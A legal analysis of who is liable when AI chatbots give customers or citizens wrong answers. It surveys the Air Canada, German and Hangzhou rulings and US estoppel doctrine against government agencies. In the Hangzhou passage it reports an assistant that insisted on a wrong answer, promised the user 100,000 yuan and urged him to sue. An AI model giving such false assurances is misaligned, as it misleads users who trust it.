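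The company also argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and will check the answers. The court saw no basis for this. It thought many people trust a computer's answer more because they believe machines make fewer mistakes than humans, which fits what users of GOV.UK Chat told its designers. The court ordered the company to stop making the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, and to pay €260 towards the cost of the association's warning letter.

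The German case is a limited guide to compensation because the association did not have to show that any patient had relied on the chatbot. The judgment was also not final in June 2026, because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Canadian and German decisions may point to a trend in which companies are in effect liable for their chatbots even without fault. That may be right for orders to stop misleading customers, but it is premature for damages, because only the Canadian decision awarded any, and it did so for negligence.

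A dispute over Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, raised the question of whether users should check answers themselves. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers. The overviews had tied the publishers to subscription scams by confusing them with unrelated companies. The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements because Google's system had written them in its own words and added claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.

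Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker is normally still liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. German press law already applies this rule to self-contained statements on a front page, because some people read no further. The same reasoning supports the Canadian tribunal's view of the "Bereavement travel" link. Links can also be of little use for checking an answer. *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026) cites an analysis in which the linked sources did not support 56% of the overviews' correct answers.

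The Munich ruling is an interim injunction, and Google said it would appeal (Reuters, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). German courts are also less united than *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) suggests when it describes courts in Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as converging on liability. The Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle and dismissed the claim because the overview was not false (PPC Land, *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, 2026). On 1 June, a Berlin court declined to treat AI summaries as Google's own commercial statements, reasoning that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites (Grünecker, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026).

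The Berlin reasoning would not have helped Air Canada or Aesthetify much, since their chatbots were describing the companies' own fares and staff. The Munich case also differs from a customer's claim in that the publishers were the subject of the false statements and had not relied on them.

In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a claim over a general-purpose assistant. A user had asked about university admissions and received wrong information about a campus. When he objected, the assistant insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in that court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) gives the court's reasons. The court held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a promise of its own. It found that the operator had not used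 the assistant to communicate any intention to pay, and that the user could not reasonably take the promise as binding. It also found that the operator had warned users prominently and taken the usual technical measures to improve accuracy, and that the user had suffered no actual harm.

The Canadian tribunal and the Chinese court agreed that a chatbot is not a separate legal person, but they drew opposite conclusions. The tribunal in British Columbia attributed the chatbot's words to Air Canada, while the court in Hangzhou attributed the other chatbot's promise to no one. The chatbots' different purposes help explain this. The Chinese operator's service could receive questions on any subject, and the court thought the operator could not feasibly check every answer. Air Canada's chatbot was there to tell customers what the airline would do, and it covered only a few subjects, all of which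 the airline knew better than anyone. A Chinese court could well treat a company's customer service chatbot differently from a general-purpose one.

The Hangzhou ruling is final because neither side appealed. Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* dates it to January 2026, but the court announced on 29 December 2025 that the ruling had taken legal effect. As of February 2026, the full judgment was not public, so accounts of its reasoning depend on what the court chose to release.

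There is little precedent outside Canada. DLA Piper knew of no similar decision in the United States as of June 2026. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, found no reported case in South Africa by October, though they expect courts there to find the Canadian reasoning persuasive.

### Laws against blaming the AI

Some US states have ruled out part of Air Canada's defence by statute. When someone sues claiming that an AI system harmed them, California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars any defendant that developed, modified or used the system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, according to DLA Piper.

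Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 has a narrower rule. A company accused of violating the state's consumer protection statutes cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the offending statement.

These laws would have changed very little for Moffatt. The tribunal rejected the separate-entity argument without a statute, and under AB 316 Air Canada could still have argued that Moffatt should have opened the link. The California law also doesn't create a new claim, so a customer still has to prove a duty, carelessness and loss. Its main value is probably in settlement talks, where a company can no longer refuse to settle by arguing that nobody is responsible for what an AI system does.

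### Changing the facts

A disclaimer above the chat window, warning that answers might be wrong, would have weakened Moffatt's case on reasonable reliance but probably not defeated it. When the tribunal asked why customers should have to double-check, Air Canada could have replied that it had told them to. But a general warning does not tell customers which answers are doubtful, and the answer Moffatt received was specific, down to a form and a deadline. Prominent warnings helped the operator in Hangzhou, while the court in Hamm refused to assume that consumers distrust chatbots. McMillan recommends disclaimers but cautions that they may not fully protect a company. Air Canada would have had a much better defence if the answer itself had told customers to confirm the refund rule before booking than with a general disclaimer.

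A customer who had opened the link and read the correct rule would have a far weaker claim. Moffatt won partly because they had no reason to know which part of the website was right. A sensible person who had seen both versions would know that one was wrong and ask before spending $1,600. That customer could still win if they had pointed out the contradiction and the chatbot had insisted on the 90 days, or if an agent had confirmed it by phone, because relying on the answer would then look reasonable again. The timing would also matter, because someone who found the rule only after buying a non-refundable ticket had already relied on the chatbot.

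A claim based on an absurdly generous promise, such as free flights for life for anyone who has lost a grandparent, would fail because no reasonable person would book a trip relying on it and the customer would usually have lost nothing. Less extreme promises are harder to judge. A 50% discount for bereaved customers sounds generous, but it is roughly what Air Canada offered, so a customer can hardly be expected to recognise when a chatbot's offer of one is false. How the customer got the answer would also matter. The court in Hamm left open whether a company is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with leading questions, so a judge should read the whole conversation and not just the sentence in the screenshot.

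If Air Canada had produced a term in its tariff excluding liability for wrong information on its website, it would still have had to show that the term was part of Moffatt's contract and that it covered the chatbot. Consumer law in many countries also limits how far a business can exclude liability through its standard terms. A tribunal might hesitate to enforce a clause that let the airline advise customers how to claim a refund and then deny responsibility for the advice. The same clause would be much more likely to be enforced between two businesses with lawyers.

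### When another claim would serve better

Negligence suited Moffatt's facts, but it requires proof of carelessness, and the evidence about that is mostly in the company's hands. The main alternatives look like this:

| Claim | What the customer has to show | What the customer can get | When it works better than negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The chatbot's statement became a binding term | The promised benefit, or its value | The company was careful, or the discount never existed |
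| Promissory estoppel | A clear promise, and reasonable reliance on it | The company has to keep its word, at least in part | The company is the one demanding money or, in the US, there is no contract |
| Consumer law | The statement was misleading, with further conditions that vary by country | An order to stop and, in some countries, compensation | Many customers have received the same wrong answer |

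A contract claim would treat the chatbot's answer as an offer to refund the difference if Moffatt bought tickets and applied within 90 days, and the purchase as Moffatt's acceptance. The claim does not depend on how well the airline tested its chatbot, because a company that breaks a term is normally liable however careful it was. It is difficult, though, to show that a chatbot's reply was a commitment and not just information about a policy. The written terms may also say that they are the whole agreement, one of the possibilities Low raised about the missing tariff.

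Promissory estoppel applies the general idea of estoppel to promises. It stops a party from going back on a promise when another has reasonably relied on it to their cost. In England and Canada it generally works only as a defence, so it would not have let Moffatt sue for the refund. It would have been useful if Air Canada had paid the refund and then demanded the money back. Courts in the United States go further and will sometimes enforce a promise on this basis even where there is no contract. Imagine that a shop's chatbot promises to hold a sofa at the sale price until Saturday, and a customer hires a van to collect it. If the shop sells the sofa on Friday, an American court might award her the cost of the van. (Estoppel is much harder to use against a public body.)

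Consumer law may be the best route when the sums are small and the error is widespread. Few people will sue over a few hundred dollars, and most people who got the same wrong answer will not have kept a screenshot. In the Hamm case, an association could act on three recorded answers without finding a patient who had suffered a loss, and the resulting order protects everyone who uses the chatbot afterwards. But such an order does not compensate people already misled. Some consumer statutes let individuals claim compensation, so a customer in Moffatt's position should check the local law before relying on negligence alone.

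## Judging a claim against a government: estoppel and its limits

In the United States, someone misled by a public body's chatbot has a much weaker claim than Air Canada's customer, who won by proving negligent misrepresentation. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the federal government for wrongs its employees commit, excludes misrepresentation claims, whether the false statement was careless or deliberate. People who want to hold the government to its advice therefore usually argue estoppel, and they usually lose. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Estoppel*, an archived page of its legal manual, no Supreme Court decision has applied the doctrine against the federal government. States and cities have their own rules, and New York's are almost as strict.

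### What a claimant has to prove

Promissory estoppel, which customers sometimes use against companies, concerns promises. Claims against governments usually involve equitable estoppel, which concerns false statements of fact. The elements come from the ordinary law between private parties, as set out in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984):

1. One party made a definite false statement and had reason to believe the other would rely on it.
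2. The other party relied on it reasonably, which means that it neither knew nor should have known that the statement was misleading.
3. It changed its position for the worse as a result.

These elements are only the minimum that a claimant must prove against the government. The Court reasoned that when an official's mistake stops the government from enforcing a law, every citizen loses some of the benefit of living under that law. But it declined to rule out estoppel altogether, because citizens also have an interest in "some minimum standard of decency, honor, and reliability" from their government. Courts still have not settled how much more a claimant must prove.

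### How Community Health Services lost

Community Health Services was a nonprofit that treated patients at home under Medicare, a federal health insurance programme. In 1975 it began to receive a federal job-training grant that paid some of its staff. It asked Travelers, the insurance company that handled its Medicare payments for the government, whether it could charge those salaries to Medicare as well. Travelers' Medicare manager said it could, because the grant counted as "seed money". The nonprofit asked again several times (an appeals court counted five conversations in all) and got the same answer each time.

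Over three years it received $71,480 this way, and its annual budget grew from about $200,000 to about $900,000. Travelers should have referred the question to the Department of Health and Human Services at the start, but did so only in August 1977. The department replied that the grant was not seed money, and Travelers demanded repayment. (A missed notice later took the first year's payments out of the dispute, which left about $63,800.)

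The nonprofit had already spent the money on patients, and the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that repaying it might lead to bankruptcy, but held that this was not enough to show detriment. The nonprofit had lost no legal right and only had to return money it should never have received. It would have needed to prove that repayment would leave it significantly worse off than if it had never received the money.

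Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she qualifies for a housing payment, and she receives it for a year before the agency asks for it back. Under *Heckler*, having spent the money probably does not count as detriment. She would have a much stronger case for detriment if the chatbot had wrongly told her that she did not qualify and she had missed the deadline to apply, because she would have lost a payment she was entitled to.

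The nonprofit also failed to show that its reliance was reasonable. As a Medicare provider, it had a duty to know the payment rules, and it knew that Travelers was a "mere conduit" that could pass questions on but not decide them. The appeals court had thought that the nonprofit had nobody else to ask, but the Supreme Court replied that this would not make Travelers' opinion any more reliable. The Court also objected that the advice was oral.

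The Court treated the nonprofit's question to Travelers as evidence that it knew the point was doubtful. This reasoning would be unfair to chatbot users if courts applied it strictly, because everyone who asks a chatbot a question has some doubt about the answer. It is reasonable for an organisation that handles Medicare accounts every year, but it would be a poor reason to reject a claim from someone applying for a benefit for the first time.

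### Wheat insurance and the duty to know the rules

The U.S. Supreme Court based an earlier decision, *Federal Crop Ins. Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), on the expectation that people who deal with the government know its rules. In March 1945, farmers in Idaho applied to a government-owned company for insurance on 460 acres of spring wheat. They told the company's local agent that they were reseeding 400 of those acres, which had already been sown with winter wheat. The agent said the whole crop was insurable. Drought destroyed most of it in July, and the company refused to pay because its regulations excluded reseeded wheat.

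The Court accepted that the farmers had reasonably believed the agent and assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay, but it still ruled against them. The company had published its regulations in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, seven weeks before the farmers applied. Once published, the regulations bound everyone who sought the insurance, whether or not they had read them, and it did not matter that the agent was unaware of the rule.

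Four of the nine justices dissented. Justice Jackson thought it absurd to assume that farmers read the Federal Register, and wrote that a farmer who tried to keep up with it "would never get time to plant any crops". He also saw no reason why citizens should have a duty to deal correctly with the government if the government had no such duty to them.

Jackson's account of how people behave is more realistic, and it is close to the Canadian tribunal's view of Air Canada's customer. Under *Merrill*, a farmer is expected to check what the government's own agent tells him against a legal journal. So if a federal agency's chatbot linked to the correct rule, the link would strengthen the agency's already strong defence, even though a similar link did not save Air Canada.

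### The bus driver and the outdated form

The case closest to a chatbot error is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a Navy welder, had to stop work in 1981 because of poor eyesight and began receiving a federal disability pension. He took a part-time job driving a school bus. Under the 1981 rules, he would lose the pension if he earned at least 80% of his old job's current pay in two consecutive years. In 1982 Congress shortened this to one year.

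From 1982 to 1985 Richmond earned an average of $12,494 a year, under the limit. In 1986 he had the chance to work overtime, so he asked a personnel specialist at his old Navy workplace how much he could earn. The specialist explained the two-year rule and gave him a form from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the agency that ran the pension, which stated the same rule. The form had been correct when OPM wrote it in 1981. Richmond worked the overtime and earned $19,936. When he went back to the Navy office in January 1987, the staff gave him the same wrong advice. OPM then stopped his pension for six months, which cost him $3,993.

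A review board rejected his claim because the wrong advice had come from the Navy and not from OPM. Richmond appealed without a lawyer and won. The Federal Circuit's *Richmond v. Office of Personnel Management* (1988) held that he had every reason to trust a letter on OPM letterhead signed by one of its senior officials. The judges also thought it was at least reckless to hand out a summary of a law that Congress had changed years earlier.

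### Why the Supreme Court ruled against him

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. Its main argument does not depend on how reasonable Richmond was or how careless the Navy had been:

1. The Appropriations Clause of the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only when a law provides for it.
2. Congress had set aside money for disability pensions "as provided by" the pension statute.
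3. The statute ended the pension of anyone who earned 80% of their old pay in a single year, and Richmond had done so.
4. Congress had therefore provided no money for the pension payments he was claiming, and a court could not order the government to make them just because an official had misled him.

The Court also warned that under the opposite rule, officials who disliked a benefit cut could tell people that it did not apply, and estoppel would then require the Treasury to pay. Congress would lose control of spending to whoever gave the advice.

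The Court also drew on the Federal Tort Claims Act. Richmond called his claim estoppel, but its substance was that a government employee had misinformed him, and Congress had excluded such claims from the Act. The Court did not want to use estoppel to allow a claim that Congress had refused to allow in tort. The exclusion is good evidence that Congress did not want to pay for wrong advice in general, but it is little help in judging whether Congress wanted someone like Richmond to lose a pension he would otherwise have kept.

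The Court also feared that liability would produce "not more reliable advice, but less advice". Agencies would restrict the information they gave out, and people who could not afford a lawyer or accountant would suffer most. The government would also face an unpredictable number of claims, some of them invented. The opinion includes no figures to support these predictions.

Congress can pay people who relied on bad advice, and the Court gave an example. In 1981, the Court rejected an estoppel claim from a woman who had lost 12 months of Social Security benefits because an employee wrongly told her that she was not eligible and she did not apply in writing. In 1989, Congress passed a law under which the agency treats such people as having applied on the day they received the wrong information, or on the day they became eligible if that was later. But the law covers misinformation from "any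 officer or employee" of the Social Security Administration. On an ordinary reading, the chatbot on the agency's phone line is neither, so the law might not help a caller it misled unless the agency or a court interpreted the wording generously.

### The justices who disagreed

Seven of the nine justices voted against Richmond, but one of them, Justice Stevens, called the constitutional argument a "red herring". He argued that Congress appropriates money for programmes, not for each payment, so a payment that an agency makes because it has misread a statute still comes out of money that Congress provided. He thought the Court should instead ask what rules should govern the pension fund, and those rules could include estoppel.

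To show how harsh the majority's rule could be, Stevens imagined the government promising a disabled serviceman that joining the reserves would not affect his pension, then calling him up briefly just to raise his earnings and cancel the pension for good. He doubted that the Court would allow this. But he thought *Merrill* decided Richmond's case, where the loss was temporary and overtime pay partly offset it. Richmond earned about $7,400 more in 1986 than in an average earlier year, so he came out ahead financially, though he had to work for the extra money.

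Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, thought Richmond should be paid. Marshall pointed out that Richmond had gone to his former government employer, asked the right question and received the answer in writing. He argued that courts often read fair exceptions into statutes that seem to have none. His main example was Moser, a foreign citizen who claimed exemption from US military service after the State Department wrongly told him he could still become a citizen if he did. The Court later allowed Moser to become a citizen, although the statute appeared to bar him. Even if the pension statute could not be read that way, Marshall thought a court could refuse to let the government raise the Appropriations Clause against someone it had misled.

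He also answered the point about cost by noting that lower courts had been open to estoppel claims for almost 30 years without anyone noticing a drain on public funds. That is better evidence than the majority had, but those courts had rarely found for claimants, so we can learn less from it about what a generous rule would cost.

Justices White and Blackmun joined the majority but stressed that its ruling was limited. They saw a great difference between ordering the government to violate a statute and stopping it from using a discretionary power, which a court might still do.

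### A chatbot that answers from an outdated page

Richmond's legal position would hardly change if a chatbot replaced the Navy's personnel office. If OPM left the 1981 form among the documents its chatbot can search, the chatbot could find it, summarise it accurately and tell Richmond that he can exceed the limit for one year. New York's chatbot made much the same kind of error when it gave the old minimum wage. Richmond would still lose the $3,993, because the Court's main argument concerns what Congress appropriated, which doesn't depend on the source of the wrong advice.

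If the wrong answer came from a portal such as America.gov, the agency deciding the claim could also object, as the review board did in Richmond's case, that the answer came from someone else. The Federal Circuit thought it unfair to penalise Richmond for asking his former employer when nobody had warned him against it. The Supreme Court did not rule on this point, so it remains arguable.

Some of the policy arguments apply less well to a chatbot than to the Navy. The Court quoted an earlier judge who said that nobody can expect perfect performance from hundreds of thousands of employees across a continent. A chatbot is one system, and removing an outdated page corrects the answer for everyone. But one outdated page can mislead thousands of people before anyone notices, so if the government had to honour wrong answers, a chatbot could make the cost much less predictable.

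How much harm "less advice" would do depends on how good the advice is. The Court assumed that officials are conscientious and usually right, so the public would lose a lot if they stopped answering. That assumption may hold for a chatbot that is right nine times out of ten on questions where a mistake does little harm, but it did not hold for New York's chatbot on employment and housing law. If fear of liability had made the city withdraw those answers, business owners and their workers would probably have been better off.

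### Affirmative misconduct

The Supreme Court has repeatedly left open whether "affirmative misconduct" by officials could support estoppel. The idea goes back to a 1961 case in which a US consular official had wrongly told a woman that she could not return to the United States while pregnant. Her son was born abroad and later claimed citizenship. The Court held that this well-meant advice fell far short of the kind of misconduct that might help him, but did not explain what would have been enough.

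Federal appeals courts have had to work out a definition themselves, and they disagree. Each of these courts, known as circuits, covers a group of states or a particular kind of case. The Sixth Circuit compared several definitions in *MI Express Inc v. United States* (2004), also known as *Michigan Express Inc*, a dispute over a fine connected with the sale of a business. It settled on an act that intentionally or recklessly misleads the claimant. The Second Circuit takes a different approach in immigration cases.

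No court seems to have ruled yet on a claim over a public body's chatbot. The known chatbot rulings concern private operators, such as the cosmetic surgery clinic in the German case that Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, describes. The last column of this table is therefore a prediction:

| Appeals court | What counts as affirmative misconduct | Would it count if an agency knowingly left a wrong answer in place? |
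|---|---|---|
| Fourth Circuit | Lying, with malice | Almost certainly not |
| Fifth and Sixth Circuits | Misleading someone intentionally or recklessly | Possibly, if the agency knew about that particular error |
| Seventh Circuit | An affirmative act to misrepresent or mislead | Doubtful, unless the agency wanted people to believe the wrong answer |
| Second Circuit | Has included breaking a mandatory procedure | Perhaps, if a binding rule required the agency to correct the answer |

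A claimant would need to show more than that the agency knew its chatbot sometimes made mistakes, because every chatbot makes mistakes and running one would otherwise always be misconduct. The claim would be much stronger if someone had reported the specific wrong answer, the agency had understood the report and could easily have fixed the problem, and the chatbot then gave the same answer to the claimant. The defense that the agency had merely failed to act would be weak, because the agency chose to keep the tool running and the tool went on giving new answers.

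New York City came close to this situation when it kept its chatbot online for almost two years after journalists reported specific errors in its answers. A federal agency that left a reported error uncorrected for that long would struggle to call it mere negligence. But the city corrected some of the answers and strengthened its warnings. A clear warning makes it harder to prove that the operator misled anyone or that the user reasonably relied on the answer.

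A claimant would not receive a payment that a statute forbids even if a court found the government's wrong advice reckless. The Federal Circuit had called the outdated form reckless, and the Supreme Court ruled against Richmond without deciding whether that was correct.

### Claims that do not seek public money

The limits of *Richmond* matter most to someone who wants a status, a permit or another chance to apply. The federal government rarely loses on estoppel, but it did in the Second Circuit's *Schwebel v. Crandall* (2020). Ronnit Schwebel, a German citizen who had lived in the United States since she was eight, applied for permanent residence in 2007, at age 17. Her lawyer posted the application early to allow for delays, and the immigration service received it four days before the filing period opened.

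The service's rules required it to reject the application as improperly filed. It did not reject or acknowledge the application, but it accepted a medical report that Schwebel sent in August. It did not answer her lawyer's inquiries until February 2010, and then said that it had no record of the application. If Schwebel had known about the problem in 2007, she could have reapplied in the six weeks left in the filing period. By the time visas were available again, she was over 21 and no longer qualified as a child.

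The court held that the government committed affirmative misconduct by ignoring a mandatory procedure, and barred it from reopening her case or trying to deport her. The court limited the ruling to these exceptional facts and warned that similar bureaucratic errors might not qualify.

*Schwebel* could help someone who got the wrong filing date from an agency's chatbot, but only if the agency had also broken a binding rule. A regulation requiring the agency to correct known errors or notify affected users might count, but an internal accuracy target probably would not.

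Estoppel is not always available against a government, even when the claimant asks for no money. The U.S. Department of Justice stresses that the rule against it applies whether or not a claim would cost the Treasury anything, and the Supreme Court has rejected such claims in several immigration cases. The Ninth Circuit rejected another in *Wilkins v. USA* (2025). Larry Wilkins wanted to stop the public from driving on a government road across his land in Montana. In 2007 a forest ranger had told him he could "relax" because the road was due to be closed, and a published proposal had also suggested it would close. But the final decision in 2016 allowed public traffic in summer and autumn.

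Wilkins and another landowner sued in 2018, and the government replied that they had missed the 12-year deadline. The landowners argued that the government should not be allowed to use the deadline because they had delayed suing in reliance on the ranger and the proposal. The court upheld a ruling that there had been no affirmative misconduct. The ranger seems to have described the plan correctly as it then stood, so their claim was weaker than one based on a plainly false answer. Chatbot users may likewise mistake a proposed rule for a final one if the chatbot doesn't mention the difference.

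### Whether a saved transcript is enough

Oral advice is still a weak basis for a claim. CPA Practice Advisor's *Tax Court Ruling* describes a couple who owed $5,400 in interest and said an IRS agent had assured them they would owe none. In 2026 the Tax Court held that such oral advice was not binding.

A chatbot conversation is in writing, so it seems to avoid the U.S. Supreme Court's objection to oral advice in *Heckler*, but how far it does depends on the Court's reasons. One was the risk of fraud, since anyone can claim that an official told them something. A transcript largely removes that risk, especially if the agency has its own log to compare with the user's screenshot.

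The Court also valued written advice because it thought that writing makes the author reflect and lets other people review and criticise the result. Scripted answers meet this standard fairly well, because lawyers can review them before release. With a language model, usually nobody at the agency has read the answer before the user acts on it. The agency can review the log later, but that may be too late. A transcript of a scripted answer should therefore carry more weight than a transcript of a generated one, although the two may look identical to the user.

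There is also the matter of authority. The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Niksich* (2026) concerned a businessman who had not reported his foreign bank accounts. IRS staff negotiated a penalty of $419,123 with him and told him the settlement was approved. He signed the agreement and paid. The IRS then refused to honour it and demanded $2,286,954. The judges agreed that everything suggested a settlement, but they relied on *Merrill* to hold that the staff had no actual authority to bind the IRS. His estoppel defence failed too. (They sent the case back to a lower court to consider whether the penalty was excessive.)

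Niksich had much stronger written evidence than any chatbot user is likely to have, including named officials, a signed form and a payment. A transcript can prove exactly what the chatbot told someone, but not that the chatbot had authority to commit the agency, which the law will rarely have given it.

The transcript is still worth saving, because it can help to prove reliance. The nonprofit in *Heckler* was an experienced Medicare provider, while most chatbot users are ordinary people. A user has a good case on the second element if the transcript shows that she gave her circumstances accurately, asked a clear question and got an unqualified answer from the responsible agency. Her case is much worse if the chatbot told her to confirm the answer and she didn't.

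### Cities and states

The Appropriations Clause applies only to federal money, so a claim against a city depends on state law. In New York, the leading case is *Parkview Associates v. City of New York*, which the state's Court of Appeals decided in 1988. It concerned a tower near Park Avenue and 96th Street in Manhattan. A 1973 zoning rule limited new buildings within 150 feet of Park Avenue to 19 storeys. In 1983 the city reduced that distance to 100 feet for some blocks further south. The new zoning map showed the 100-foot line but no longer had the "150" label for the area around 96th Street.

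The developer and the city's Department of Buildings both took the map to mean that the 100-foot line also applied to the developer's site. The department approved the plans, reviewed them again and, in November 1985, issued a permit for a building with 31 storeys beyond that line. The city noticed the mistake and stopped work on part of the building in July 1986, when construction was already well advanced.

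The court upheld the city's decision to revoke part of the permit. It held that a mistaken permit cannot prevent a city from enforcing its zoning law, even where the result is harsh. It allowed exceptions only in "the rarest cases", and ruled this one out because a reasonably diligent developer would have found the correct boundary in the text of the zoning resolution. The owner had to remove several storeys, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2013).

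Two official reviews and a written permit did not bind the city, so a chatbot's answer is very unlikely to. A shop owner who refused cash on the advice of New York's chatbot could have found the 2020 law that forbids it, so the city could almost certainly still enforce that law against the shop. Whether the owner should also pay a penalty is a separate question, with its own defences. A court might expect less of a corner-shop owner than of the developer, a professional with every reason to read the zoning text, but the rule itself does not distinguish between them.

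New York judges still follow *Parkview*. In the 2022 decision *Matter of E & S Realty, LLC v Board of Appeals*, they repeated that courts should use estoppel "sparingly and only under exceptional circumstances". There is an exception for "unusual factual situations", but the judges in *Gowanus Indus. Park, Inc. v City of New York* mentioned it only to say that it would not have applied to that dispute over parkland.

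The California Court of Appeal took a similar position in *Pettitt v. City of Fresno* (1973). The owners of a building wanted to use all of it as a beauty salon, which the city's zoning code did not allow. A trial court held that the city could not object after what it had told them. The appeal court reversed, holding that no permit "or other representation" about the use of property can bind a city if it violates the zoning ordinance. Those words are broad enough to cover an answer from a city's chatbot.

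Estoppel would also do little to help the licence applicant whose shop opened a month late. If she won, the city might have to accept her original application. She would not recover the month's rent, because estoppel only stops the city from enforcing its rule against her. To recover the rent, she would need a different claim that state law allows her to bring against a city.

Asking the city for an exception may be more productive. In *Matter of Perlbinder Holdings, LLC v Srinivasan*, a company had put up an advertising sign at considerable expense under an invalid permit from 2008. The New York Court of Appeals upheld the permit's revocation and held that the spending gave the company no right to keep the sign. The New York Appellate Digest's *Property Development Based Upon an Invalid Permit Does Not Give Rise to a vested right* explains that the proper course was to apply for a variance,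 which is official permission to depart from a zoning rule. The company could raise its good-faith reliance on the permit in that application.

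## Other protection for people who followed official advice

People who cannot use estoppel against a public body may still have other options, depending on what they want. A request to waive a penalty is the easiest to grant, because the government gives up only the punishment and the rule stays in force. Some people want the benefit or permission that the chatbot told them they would get, which the authority may have no power to give. Others want compensation for losses caused by the wrong answer, and their chances vary a lot from country to country. Nearly all of these protections were created before official chatbots existed, so it is often unclear whether they cover a chatbot's answer.

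### Penalties for doing what an official allowed

In the United States, the constitutional right to due process can protect people prosecuted for doing what an official said was lawful. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the chairman of a state commission on subversive activities told witnesses that they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. But an Ohio statute had taken that right away, and the state prosecuted them for refusing. The Supreme Court overturned convictions for refusals that followed this advice, calling them "an indefensible sort of entrapment by the State". The witnesses could have looked up the statute, just as the Idaho farmers in *Merrill* could have read the Federal Register. But unlike the farmers, who wanted the government to pay them, the witnesses only wanted to avoid punishment.

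*Cox v. Louisiana* (1965) applied the same idea to a protest against segregation in Baton Rouge. The police chief had let the protesters stand across the street from the courthouse, and the state then convicted their leader of demonstrating "near" a courthouse. The Court reversed the conviction. The word "near" is so vague that the police had to decide what it meant in practice, and the protesters were entitled to rely on what the police told them.

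The third case, *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), is the most useful for chatbot users because nobody had given the company a personal assurance. The government prosecuted the company for discharging waste into a river. The company wanted to show that the Army Corps of Engineers, the responsible agency, had long treated the law in its published regulations as covering only waste that obstructed ships. The trial judge excluded this evidence, but the Supreme Court held that the company should have been allowed to prove that the regulations had misled it and that its reliance was reasonable.

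A chatbot's answer responds to one person's question, as the police chief did, and comes from the agency as a whole, as the regulations did. If a general regulation can mislead someone in the relevant sense, a direct answer from the same agency should be able to as well. The user would still have to show that she believed the answer and that a sensible person would have believed it too, and a prominent warning would weaken her case.

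Two other obstacles remain. Lower courts usually require the advice to come from the government that brings the charge, so an answer from a city's chatbot would be little help in a federal prosecution. And the three Supreme Court cases were all criminal, while most people who follow a chatbot's wrong answer risk only a civil fine. Courts sometimes cancel civil fines on a related ground. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court struck out a $25,000 fine because the environmental agency had not given the company fair notice of how it read its own regulation. But that regulation was unclear. When the published rule is clear and only the chatbot got it wrong, the agency can reply that the rule itself was fair notice.

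### Written advice from the IRS

US tax law has a specific rule for wrong advice. Section 6404(f) of the Internal Revenue Code, which Tax Notes reproduces, requires the IRS to cancel a penalty that results from erroneous written advice, if the taxpayer meets certain conditions. A chatbot's answer meets some of them better than others:

| Condition | The Interactive Tax Assistant, a decision tree | A chatbot that generates answers to typed questions |
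|---|---|---|
| The advice was in writing | Yes | Yes |
| It came from an IRS officer or employee acting officially | Doubtful, though employees prepared the answers | More doubtful, because no employee wrote the answer |
| It answered a specific written request | Probably not, since the user mostly picks from options | Arguable, since the user types a question |
| The taxpayer reasonably relied on it | Depends on the answer and any warning | Depends on the answer and any warning |
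| The taxpayer gave adequate and accurate information | Only if the tool asked for the facts that mattered | Only if the user thought to mention them |

According to Procedurally Taxing's *Issues with Automated Guidance* (2021), the IRS's tax assistant carried a disclaimer that its answers were not written advice in response to a specific written request under section 6404(f). An agency cannot change a statute with a disclaimer, but a court would probably agree with the IRS here, mainly because the statute refers to advice from an "officer or employee". The law that protects people who received wrong information from the Social Security Administration uses the same words.

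In substance, the assistant's answers are closer to advice than the disclaimer suggests. The regulation on section 6404(f) defines advice as a response that applies tax law to the taxpayer's own facts and reaches a conclusion. The IRS's *Forms of Advice* draws a similar line between a "letter ruling", which applies the law to one taxpayer's specific facts, and an "information letter", which only points out a well-established principle. The assistant asks users about their circumstances and then tells them whether they can take a deduction, which most people would call an answer about their own case.

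Taxpayers who fall outside section 6404(f) can still argue reasonable cause. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reasonable cause and good faith exception to section 6662 penalties* (2010) bars the penalty for underpaying tax if the taxpayer had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. This rule suits chatbot users much better because it does not depend on who or what gave the advice. Under the IRS manual *Return Related Penalties in Appeals* (2025), staff who hear appeals should ask whether the taxpayer made an honest mistake, whether the dates fit the explanation, whether the taxpayer could have anticipated the problem, and whether there is enough detail to show ordinary care.

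A taxpayer who used the assistant before filing, entered accurate facts and got a clear answer has good replies to most of those questions, but proving them is harder. On its *Interactive Tax Assistant* page, the IRS promises to keep users' information anonymous and not to store it. That protects privacy but leaves the IRS with no copy of the conversation, so a user who did not save the answer has only her own account of it as evidence.

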